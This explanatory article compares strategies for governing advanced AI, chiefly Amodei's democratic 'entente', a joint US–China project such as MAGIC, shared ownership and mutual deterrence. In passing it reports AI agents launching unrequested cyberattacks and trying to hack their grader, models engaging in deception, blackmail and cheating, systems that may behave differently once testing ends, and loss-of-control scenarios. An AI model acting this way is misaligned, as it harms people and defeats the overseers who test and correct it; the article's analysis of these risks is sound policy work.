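# Alternatives to democratic AI dominance: joint projects, shared ownership and mutual deterrence

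## What is being compared, and by what tests?

Researchers and governments disagree about who should build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI), and on what terms everyone else should live with it. One prominent answer is that a coalition of democracies should win a commanding lead and keep it, a strategy that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the "entente". Others propose that rival powers build advanced AI together, that many states or investors own it jointly, or that states deter one another from seeking dominance. All of these proposals respond to the prospect that AI may become powerful enough to settle who has power over whom for a very long time.

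### The basic terms

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Developers set these numbers through training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them using enormous quantities of data until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Some companies publish their weights (their models are "open-weight"), while others guard them closely because a thief who copied them would have the whole product. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. A frontier training run is the training of a model at least as capable as any yet built. Many plans for governing AI begin with compute because chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold.

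Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, instead reserves the term for systems that do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

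The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI research is itself cognitive work. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems improving their successors. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (Pimpale) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

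According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), such a process would keep going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled software performance, over many doublings. If the first automated researchers double the performance of the next generation, but that generation manages an improvement of only 1.5 times, progress surges briefly and then slows. Past efficiency gains in several areas of software generally meet this condition, and on that basis the paper puts the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly even. This estimate extrapolates from ordinary software progress to a situation that nobody has observed, so it is best read as an informed guess. Slow experiments, drug trials and equipment shortages would hold back science outside computing, but the paper still considers a century's worth of technological progress within a decade more likely than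 not.

### Why a first builder might stay on top

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its terms on every rival. The usual term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His definition is strict and requires the holder's advantages to be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

The most familiar route to such a position is military. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can still strike back after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might remove that ability by locating hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence effective. A state with superintelligence would also speed up all its later weapons research. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a political route, in which the board of the first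 AGI project decides whom its systems obey and therefore controls the successors those systems build. Through that control, the project might become a de facto world government.

A country might even become dominant through growth alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that under ordinary exponential growth, two economies growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, however, a country could turn its output into more labour (AI systems and robots), and that labour into more output, so that growth accelerates. The essay models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. If one country starts at twice the size of another, it is three times as large by the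 time its output has doubled, and six times as large by the time its output has grown fivefold.

That model leaves out trade and imitation. If the other countries trade among themselves, they grow as a single bloc, and a leader with a quarter of world output falls behind them. The leader needs more than half, which the United States and its allies together already have. Imitation is a more serious problem, because followers can copy what a leader had to discover, and AI companies want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

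RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a modelling study from the American policy research institute, found that an early lead in AI could either fade or grow. In some simulations, the spread of technology and the friction of redirecting investment eroded the lead. In others, feedback passed a critical threshold and even a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. This could happen without self-improving AI, if deployed systems generated data for better ones or if profits paid for infrastructure that rivals could not match. The simulations do not settle which set of conditions holds in the real world, and much of the disagreement between the proposals is about that question.

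As of December 2026, American companies lead in AI by a matter of months, judging by released models. No released model yet does essentially all the cognitive work people do. On the composite index that Raschka (2026) used on December 3 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that an earlier Anthropic model had reached 93 days before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, so they are only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, and laboratories may hold stronger models in private. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the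 frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery firm Meituan, trained its model entirely on Chinese chips. If AI progress ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of development at the old pace.

### The four families of arrangement

Under the entente, a coalition of democracies seeks a decisive lead in advanced AI and uses that lead to shape the terms on which everyone else gets the technology. Other countries can share in the benefits if they support the coalition's strategy.

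In a joint project, rival powers, chiefly the United States and China, build AGI together in an institution they both oversee. Supporters hope that rivals who share one project will not race each other.

Shared ownership gives many states or investors a stake in whatever organisation builds AGI, whether or not every major rival takes part. The versions range from a US-led consortium modelled on Intelsat to private companies with shareholders worldwide. Intelsat, according to Forethought, is an international organisation founded to establish and own the global satellite communications system.

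Mutual deterrence requires no common institution. States threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, a regime that Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). States could use the same threats to enforce a verified agreement, in which they accept limits on AI development and can check that the others comply.

### The first test: catastrophe

One way to compare these arrangements is by how much each lowers the risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe could come about in three ways, and a measure that makes one less likely can easily make another more likely.

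Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and nobody can stop them. It could happen abruptly, if automated research advances faster than its safeguards. It could also happen gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies handing decisions to AI one at a time, because competitors who do so move faster, until nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy that depends on them. They think loss of control is "highly likely and the default" in an intelligence explosion run at full speed. This is a judgement about how unreliable present safeguards are, not a calculation, but their point about incentives does not depend on it. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere, whereas a government that believes it is about to lose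 an AI race might accept a risk of losing control of ten per cent or more.

War between major powers could come before anyone has built superintelligence. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack while it still can. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so these precedents are also evidence that states can hold back. A RAND study of economic competition found that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by waiting. The same reasoning, if applied to military force, would favour attacking early.

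The third channel is misuse by small groups. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, with limited expertise. AI could supply the expertise such a group lacks, and a pathogen, unlike a nerve agent, spreads by itself. Defenders can use AI too, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to keep the advantage in both biology and cybersecurity, because treatments take time to develop and the software that runs power grids and water systems may go years without repairs. The risk depends heavily on who can obtain capable models and remove their safeguards. Restricting the model weights to a few holders reduces this risk but leaves those holders with a great deal of power.

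### The second test: pluralism

Pluralism means that many states, groups and value systems keep real power over their own future. People who say they want it can mean different things.

They may mean that many states keep independent power, so that none has to take orders from a single AI superpower, or that people inside each state stay free. A state's independence doesn't guarantee its people's freedom. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AI could make tyranny more durable by replacing them. Forethought considers the possibility that a small group seizes a government and then uses obedient AI systems to run it.

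Or they may mean that the long-run future stays open to many values, including ones that hardly anybody holds yet. MacAskill and rosehadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, value a diversity of moral views partly as insurance, because if enough different parties are involved, at least some of them are likely to be thoughtful. Counting states is a poor way to measure this diversity. One reader objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots, so a single faction might come to dominate many countries.

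Suppose two AI powers deter each other so well that neither can dominate the other, and one of them uses AI to watch every citizen and crush all opposition. Deterrence has protected the independence of both states, but it has also protected from outside pressure a dictatorship whose citizens are less free than before.

### Why the long-run future comes into it

For people who care about the next centuries as well as the next decade, the main concern is lock-in, a decision or distribution of power that later generations cannot reverse. Most political mistakes can be corrected, but one made by the holder of a decisive advantage might not be, and the holder might have to choose quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century at ten times its speed, with a Cuban Missile Crisis that lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed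 a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

One coalition's victory could be very good in these circumstances. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world and impose total control at home. If somebody is going to hold that much power, it matters a great deal that they let people argue, vote and change their minds. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* replies that plans for American dominance either assume American values are superior or ignore what would be good for other countries.

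One can accept that democracies have better values than their rivals and still worry about lock-in. If the democracies of 1925 had won permanent control of the world, they would have been preferable to the fascists, but they would have fixed in place much that their citizens' grandchildren came to reject. Several of them ruled colonial empires, and decolonisation, the later waves of feminism and the spread of universal human rights had not yet happened. Keeping the future open is also risky, because worse values may win later. Forethought tries to limit lock-in in its draft treaty for an AGI project by making the arrangement interim, with definitive terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. This delays the choice of lasting rules, but the people and institutions in charge during the interim would still have a large say in them. A wider franchise would not solve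 everything either. Forethought points out that most of the beings with a stake in the outcome have not been born, and neither a coalition of democracies nor a vote of all humanity would represent them.

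## What is the entente strategy, and do the objections to it succeed?

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, mental health and poverty, and introduces the entente strategy near the end, in a discussion of peace and government. Amodei thinks AI naturally lends itself to improving health, but he sees no strong reason why it should favour democracy. It will probably make propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on, much more effective. People who want AI to protect individual rights will therefore have to fight for that outcome.

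Amodei avoids the term AGI and instead uses "powerful AI", for which he sets a higher bar. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work alone on tasks lasting weeks, and could run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He compares it to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thinks a state without powerful AI would have little hope of defending itself against one that had it.

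### The plan as Amodei first described it

The coalition begins by securing the supply chain for AI, above all the advanced chips and the machines that make them. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands developed most of this technology, so a coalition of democracies would start from a strong position. It then scales quickly, training larger models on more compute, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. This should give the coalition a clear advantage, though Amodei allows that it may be temporary.

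The coalition then uses its technical advantage in AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy for promoting democracy (the "carrot"). Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that gave other countries access to civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better to stop competing with the democracies, because they then receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

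If the strategy works, democracies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei calls this outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. He also hopes that AI would then weaken autocracies from within, because democracies could supply uncensored information and AI services that autocrats could not block. Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on a population, and Amodei imagines dissidents everywhere carrying an AI that is far better at this than Popović.

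Amodei calls the strategy his current guess at the best approach, and in a footnote he credits the name, and roughly the same plan, to a forthcoming RAND paper. Not all RAND researchers favour it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or restricting its pace. Their proposals include making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces.

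Some also support a coalition on practical grounds. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, modelled the cost of building data centres in different countries and found that a one-year delay would add more to the cost of an American facility than a doubling of electricity prices would. It concluded that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that democracies should pool their land, power, capital and supply chains. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI* describes a US-led group that has begun something similar for supply chains, from minerals to logistics. Its other members are Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom.

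### From scaling quickly to slowing down

In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to autocracies would also give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". The recipe is so simple, he argued, that if one company holds back, others will build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce a promise to stop. He did think a slight slowdown was possible, because denying chips to autocracies would set them back by a few years and democracies could use that time to take more care while still winning comfortably. He did not expect the delay to last longer, because autocracies would eventually make their own chips.

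Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability if they acted at once. In its favourable scenario, China would not match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable one, Chinese models would trail by only a few months, and cheap Chinese AI would run in Chinese-built data centres across many poorer countries.

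Two estimates of compute support the case. In one analysis of company roadmaps, Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total processing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. A separate study estimates that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. The Huawei figure for 2026 implies a ratio of 25 to 1, but it compares the annual output of two manufacturers, one of which sells to customers around the world. The elevenfold figure compares the compute that developers in each country could use, and it depends on policies that Anthropic was still asking for.

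Neither figure converts directly into months, but a rough estimate is possible. If leading developers multiply their training compute by four every year, a rival with one-eleventh of their compute would reach any given scale about 21 months later (log 11 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years). If they multiply it by ten every year, the delay would be about 12 months. Anthropic's range is therefore reasonable if a rival can catch up only by acquiring compute.

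So far Chinese developers have found other ways to keep up. Anthropic acknowledges their talent but mostly blames two loopholes. Chinese companies smuggle American chips or rent time on them in foreign data centres, and they practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest those outputs. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. When Anthropic wrote, American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

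It is too early to say how much these measures will widen the gap. The comparisons described earlier put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind an equivalent American one, far short of the lead Anthropic wants. The loopholes may explain that, or good ideas may spread quickly and compute may matter less than Anthropic thinks. Meituan's model, trained entirely on Chinese chips, is some evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a good reason to check its explanation against others.

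Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, focused less on the lead in AI and more on the coalition. It proposed that members share chips and chip-making equipment freely among themselves while denying them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, spread the economic benefits, defend one another with AI, and cooperate if automation caused unemployment. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, but would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards, ideally including the whole world. This is more like an alliance with entry requirements than the contest for supremacy he described in 2024, although he still wanted to make staying outside it increasingly unattractive.

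The largest change came on September 12, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

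His plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and need government support.
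3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Puel (2026) treats this as a reversal of the January position in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent. That is right about pace, since in January Amodei would accept only a slight moderation and in September he hoped to gain an extra year or two. His view of who should lead changed much less, because he expected pacing to leave the American lead intact. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He restated the third step as coordination with China on safety combined with continued export controls, and proposed legislation including speed limits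 to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion.

### Two reasons for wanting a lead

Supporters defend the strategy with two arguments, which sometimes favor different policies. The value argument is that whoever leads in AI will set the rules for its use, so the leader should be a democracy. The safety argument is that a developer well ahead of its rivals has time to be careful.

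Anthropic's version of the value argument begins with the danger that AI could replace the people repression depends on. Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitored communications, and China exports such technology to other autocracies. Anthropic expects the political system that produces the most advanced AI to shape the norms for everyone else.

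This argument depends on more than a lead in model quality. Anthropic itself names four areas of competition: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and each country's political stability during the economic upheaval. A country with slightly weaker models could win much of the world market by charging less for them. The argument also depends on the coalition staying democratic and using its power well.

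A lead would not by itself help people already living under authoritarian rule. Amodei fears a stalemate like the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with repression inside each bloc. To prevent that, the coalition would have to contain or change other governments, a much more ambitious aim than staying ahead of them.

The safety argument depends on different conditions. The leader has to know roughly how far ahead it is, which is difficult when laboratories keep their best models private. It also has to use the time its lead provides to work on safety, and that time has to help. Amodei argues that it would help now because current models show plenty of the dangerous behaviour that researchers need to study. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to show that behaviour.

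Domestic competition may be a bigger obstacle than foreign competition. The leading American companies compete mainly with one another, so even if the country leads by 18 months, a company that slows down for that long could fall behind its American rivals. Amodei's second step is meant to address this problem, and the safety argument depends on it at least as much as on export controls.

How the coalition gets its lead also matters, because withholding chips from its rival gains time, while speeding up its own work brings dangerous systems sooner for everyone. The 2024 plan called for both, but the later essays rely increasingly on withholding chips, which fits the safety argument much better.

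The two arguments conflict over what to do with the lead. Suppose the coalition is 18 months ahead and spends 12 months on testing, which cuts its lead to 6 months. Someone who cares mainly about who sets the rules will then want it to stop using up the lead. Anthropic's favourable scenario assumes that the lead keeps growing, so this problem doesn't arise. The lead might grow if a shortage of chips slowed China by as much as caution slowed the United States, but no evidence yet shows that this would happen.

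Anthropic also argues that it is safer for American developers to reach advanced AI first because Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In a US government test that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These large differences matter for misuse, particularly when anyone can download the model. They are much weaker evidence about loss of control, and the incident that changed Amodei's mind about pace happened at an American company.

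### A race that nobody can win

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor whose research group works on AI safety, rejected the strategy the same month Amodei proposed it. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose disastrously as soon as either one reaches the goal. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the West scales quickly, China will almost certainly follow, and both will cut corners.

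He was pessimistic about control because he thought existing methods achieved little. Companies have mostly trained language models not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to want harmful things. He expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids was extremely primitive. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company claiming to have a secret plan must be lying, because a company with a real one would publish it, preferring that a competitor control its own AGI than that a machine take over the Earth.

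In his January essay, Amodei replies to pessimists in general. He says they mistake a plausible story about incentives for a proof, and that people who build AI systems have often seen such neat predictions fail. But he also reports that AI models have engaged in deception, blackmail and cheating, and he accepts that a catastrophic failure is a real possibility. He and Tegmark disagree mainly about how likely such a failure is.

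The strength of the value argument depends on how likely a race is to end with nobody in control of the AI, since a permanent dictatorship requires a dictator who still controls it. If nine races in ten ended with nobody in control, who won would matter only in the tenth. If only one in ten ended that way, who won would matter a great deal, and a coalition might reasonably accept some extra danger to keep an authoritarian government from winning. No one can yet measure this probability, but the events of 2026 have made low estimates harder to defend.

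Tegmark's argument also has a problem. If both governments understood that the race was suicidal, China would have no reason to follow the West into it. The entente provokes a race only if at least one government believes that AGI can be controlled, or would rather risk losing control than certainly lose to its rival. A coalition that held back would therefore need some assurance that the other government shared Tegmark's view, and declaring the race suicidal would not provide that assurance.

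Tegmark proposes that countries build "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards out of self-interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and developers would have to prove that their systems met them. He wants numerical guarantees like those for jet engines, whose failure rate he puts below 0.0001 per cent per hour. AGI would have to wait until a developer could offer such a guarantee, even if that took decades. Once the United States and China had adopted standards, they could together press everyone else to comply.

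This would remove the reason for racing if it worked, but the definition treats much of the problem as already solved. A regulator can apply the rule "build only AI that we can control" only if it can tell which systems those are. No accepted test yet gives a failure rate for a system that might behave differently once it detects that testing has ended. The plan also needs China to adopt and keep equivalent standards, which is the cooperation that Amodei thought unobtainable in January.

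Tegmark's objection succeeds against the advice to scale quickly, which Amodei has since abandoned for similar reasons. The objection is weaker against export controls, which can slow a rival without speeding up anyone else. Tegmark has since described a camp within AI safety that thinks superintelligence is inevitable and so wants its own side to build it. Amodei's recent essays fit that description only partly, because he now wants binding limits on the side he favours.

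### Whether the strategy provokes its rival

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the American political magazine Current Affairs, associates the word "entente" with 1914, when two armed alliances turned a local crisis into a world war. Its main objection is that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one state takes measures it considers defensive, another sees them as preparations for attack, and each arms against the other. The essay also objects to his division of the world into democracies and autocracies. It argues for judging governments by whether they are aggressive abroad, since an autocracy may oppress its own people without threatening anyone else.

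Amodei's own writing provides some of the best evidence for this argument. His original plan is to gain military superiority and get adversaries to give up competing. The January essay supports using AI to help democratic intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". It also considers a stronger version of his position, that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who read these passages could reasonably conclude that the coalition meant to end Communist Party rule. An offer of medicines and economic growth will not reassure a government that expects to lose everything if it falls behind.

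Supporters answer that China would compete anyway. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its major programmes for domestic chips years before the United States imposed export controls, and Amodei argues that China will build its own chip industry whatever the Americans sell it. This is persuasive about chips, but it does not show that China would have pursued superintelligence at full speed without a rival openly trying to build it first. A government can want a semiconductor industry for many reasons, including to make phones, cars and ordinary military equipment.

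A better reply is that export controls may leave Beijing less able to race, even if they make it more eager to. For a few years the lost capacity could outweigh the added eagerness, but after that China will have its own chips and may still be as eager. The coalition would therefore need to use those years to reach some settlement. Amodei's November essay moves in that direction by proposing coordination with China while the controls remain in force.

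Anthropic claims that a large lead would help such talks because the United States would have more to offer and more to threaten with. That may be right, but the weaker party could also suspect that any safety agreement was a way of making its inferiority permanent. A growing American lead would also strengthen Beijing's incentive to strike early. How an insecure government would weigh these considerations depends on its particular leaders, and neither side in this dispute has much evidence about them.

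The objection that the entente strategy would provoke China does not defeat every version of it. A coalition could impose export controls and still promise to leave the Chinese government in place, but that promise would be incompatible with also pursuing military supremacy and trying to undermine that government. The coalition would have to give up much of the 2024 plan to get China's cooperation on safety.

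### Whether the leading democracy stays democratic

The value argument assumes that the coalition's leader will remain a democracy, and Amodei shares much of his critics' concern that it might not. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize or entrench power, and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of his own industry. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. A democratic government, too, could use AI in place of people who might refuse an illegal order, and Amodei notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

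According to The Decoder, his general rule is that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He regards mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. The June essay proposes that autonomous weapons be subject to courts, legislation and senior human commanders, and that no government use them against its own citizens. It also proposes that the US government lose the power to buy bulk personal data from private companies and analyse it for surveillance, and that anyone facing state action have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the state uses against them.

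These are sensible safeguards, but few of them exist. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, a January 2026 commentary by Shakeel Hashim in Transformer, notes that California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, while Amodei expected that powerful AI might be one or two years away. Hashim was writing about rules for AI companies, but limits on a government's own power are usually harder to pass because the people they would restrain must approve them.

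The same issue of Transformer reported that the Pentagon would not agree to a $200 million contract with Anthropic until the company lifted its restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapon targeting and for surveillance inside the United States. Anthropic wanted to keep those restrictions. A private company was therefore defending a limit that Amodei himself says the law should impose, and a company can change its mind or lose the contract to a less scrupulous competitor.

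Current Affairs also applies the point to American conduct abroad. It argues that the United States has a far worse record of aggression than China in this century, citing the wars that followed the attacks of September 11, the seizure of Venezuela's president and threats to take Greenland. It considers China the more trustworthy power. China's restraint so far may be partly due to its weakness, and it could behave differently with a decisive advantage. But such an advantage could also change how the United States behaves, so the concern remains even if China is not more trustworthy.

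Supporters can fairly reply that even an imperfect democracy has elections, independent courts and a press that publishes articles like the one in Current Affairs. The Chinese public has no comparable means of correcting its government. If either a democracy or China is going to lead, this difference is a strong reason to prefer the democracy.

Democratic institutions are a weaker reason to seek a lead that nobody could challenge, because a future American government might inherit that lead after weakening them. In principle, the other members of the coalition could act as a check. They control parts of the chip supply chain, so threatening to withhold supplies would give them leverage. But in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, every leading laboratory is American. Allies that depend on American models for their defence and much of their economy would find it hard to refuse the United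 States anything.

This objection is more serious than the charge of provocation because it concerns the strategy's purpose. A democratic lead is worth having only if limits on government use of AI are in place before the capability arrives. Amodei recommends such limits, but a government could adopt his proposed export controls without them, and it has more reason to adopt the controls than the limits.

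### Risks that cross the coalition's borders

A coalition could keep its lead and its democratic character and still fail to protect its members. Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute makes this objection to the June essay in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). He notes that an engineered pathogen or an AI system beyond human control would threaten people inside and outside the coalition alike. He argues that managing such risks takes verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, which may be in a country that the coalition distrusts, and states are more likely to comply with rules that they helped to write.

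Ryan particularly criticises the essay for presenting developing countries only as recipients of benefits. Many of them have hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic and infrastructure with weak defences against cyberattack, so they are among the most exposed to AI's dangers. He wants them to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. He also proposes a UN process on verification and a body, with authority beyond any one coalition, that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

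Ryan concedes that verification is difficult. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of negotiation. He takes this as a reason to start early, but it also suggests that his own proposal could fail, since a global AI body would now need the consent of the United States more than that of any other state.

Part of Ryan's objection is easy to answer, because only a few countries can train frontier models. Rules for the companies there could remove much of the danger without a universal treaty. The United States has most of the leading companies, and safety tests there would protect Brazilians and Nigerians as well as Americans. Amodei also wants the coalition to coordinate the kind of testing Ryan asks for.

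The answer fails for China, which is outside the coalition and has the second most capable AI industry in the world. Anthropic itself warns that Chinese laboratories release powerful models as open weights, which anyone can misuse. Export controls may limit what those laboratories build in future, but they cannot recall models that people have already downloaded or let inspectors see what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

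Amodei has moved partly towards Ryan's position on this. In January he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but made an exception for biological weapons, since even dictators do not want a massive bioterrorist attack. By September he had made global coordination the third step of his plan. Coordination among democracies can still be useful if it comes first, much as NATO existed alongside the nuclear treaties. But it covers only part of the risk, and the original strategy does not address the rest.

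Ryan's favourite precedent, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, also shows how hard it will be to combine wide participation with a protected lead. The treaty brought rivals into one inspection system, but on unequal terms. Five states kept their nuclear weapons, while the others gave up the option of having them in return for civilian technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. The entente offers its adversaries a similar exchange, the benefits of AI if they stop competing. China, one of the five states that kept their weapons, would now have to accept the position of the others.

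## Could rival powers build AGI together in one project?

A joint project would offer China a share of control over AGI, which the entente does not. In return, both China and the United States would have to give up building AGI at home.

In the main proposal of this kind, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (October 2023) described an institution that would have a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. They suggested that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion it, with an early promise that every other country could join. They deliberately did not address whether governments would agree to any of this.

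### How MAGIC would work

The monopoly depends on a moratorium, under which member states would forbid anyone outside MAGIC to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. They would order cloud companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers, to block larger training runs, and they would check one another's enforcement. In time they would also need a directory of advanced chips. Countries that stayed out or broke the rules would lose access to those chips, their designs and the equipment for making them. MAGIC would therefore rely on export controls much as the entente does, but with China as a member.

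Researchers at MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to build something equally capable that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable systems. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

The facility would stand in a neutral place and have no internet connection. Each scientist would know only part of the work, accept monitoring of their private life, and risk prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that putting all the research in one place could slow it down, since many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure than a single site.

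All signatories would share the benefits. At first these would be scientific results, like the protein shapes predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, because such results cost almost nothing to pass on. If MAGIC later built general-purpose systems that it could control, members would also divide the economic gains from those.

Companies everywhere could keep developing narrow AI, such as systems that read medical scans or detect fraud. This promise is important to the plan's appeal, but it depends on where members set the compute limit. Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute, so members would have to keep lowering the limit. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, the limit would have to be 27 times lower after three years to block models with that capability. By then it might also block large medical or scientific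 models that nobody considers dangerous.

Starting late makes it harder to choose a limit. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues could say that models below the limit acted only under supervision. A limit set at the frontier of December 2026 would still allow AI agents that work on their own for long periods, while one set at the level of GPT-4 would cover most of what the leading companies now sell, as well as open-weight models that can no longer be recalled.

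### What else people call a "CERN for AI"

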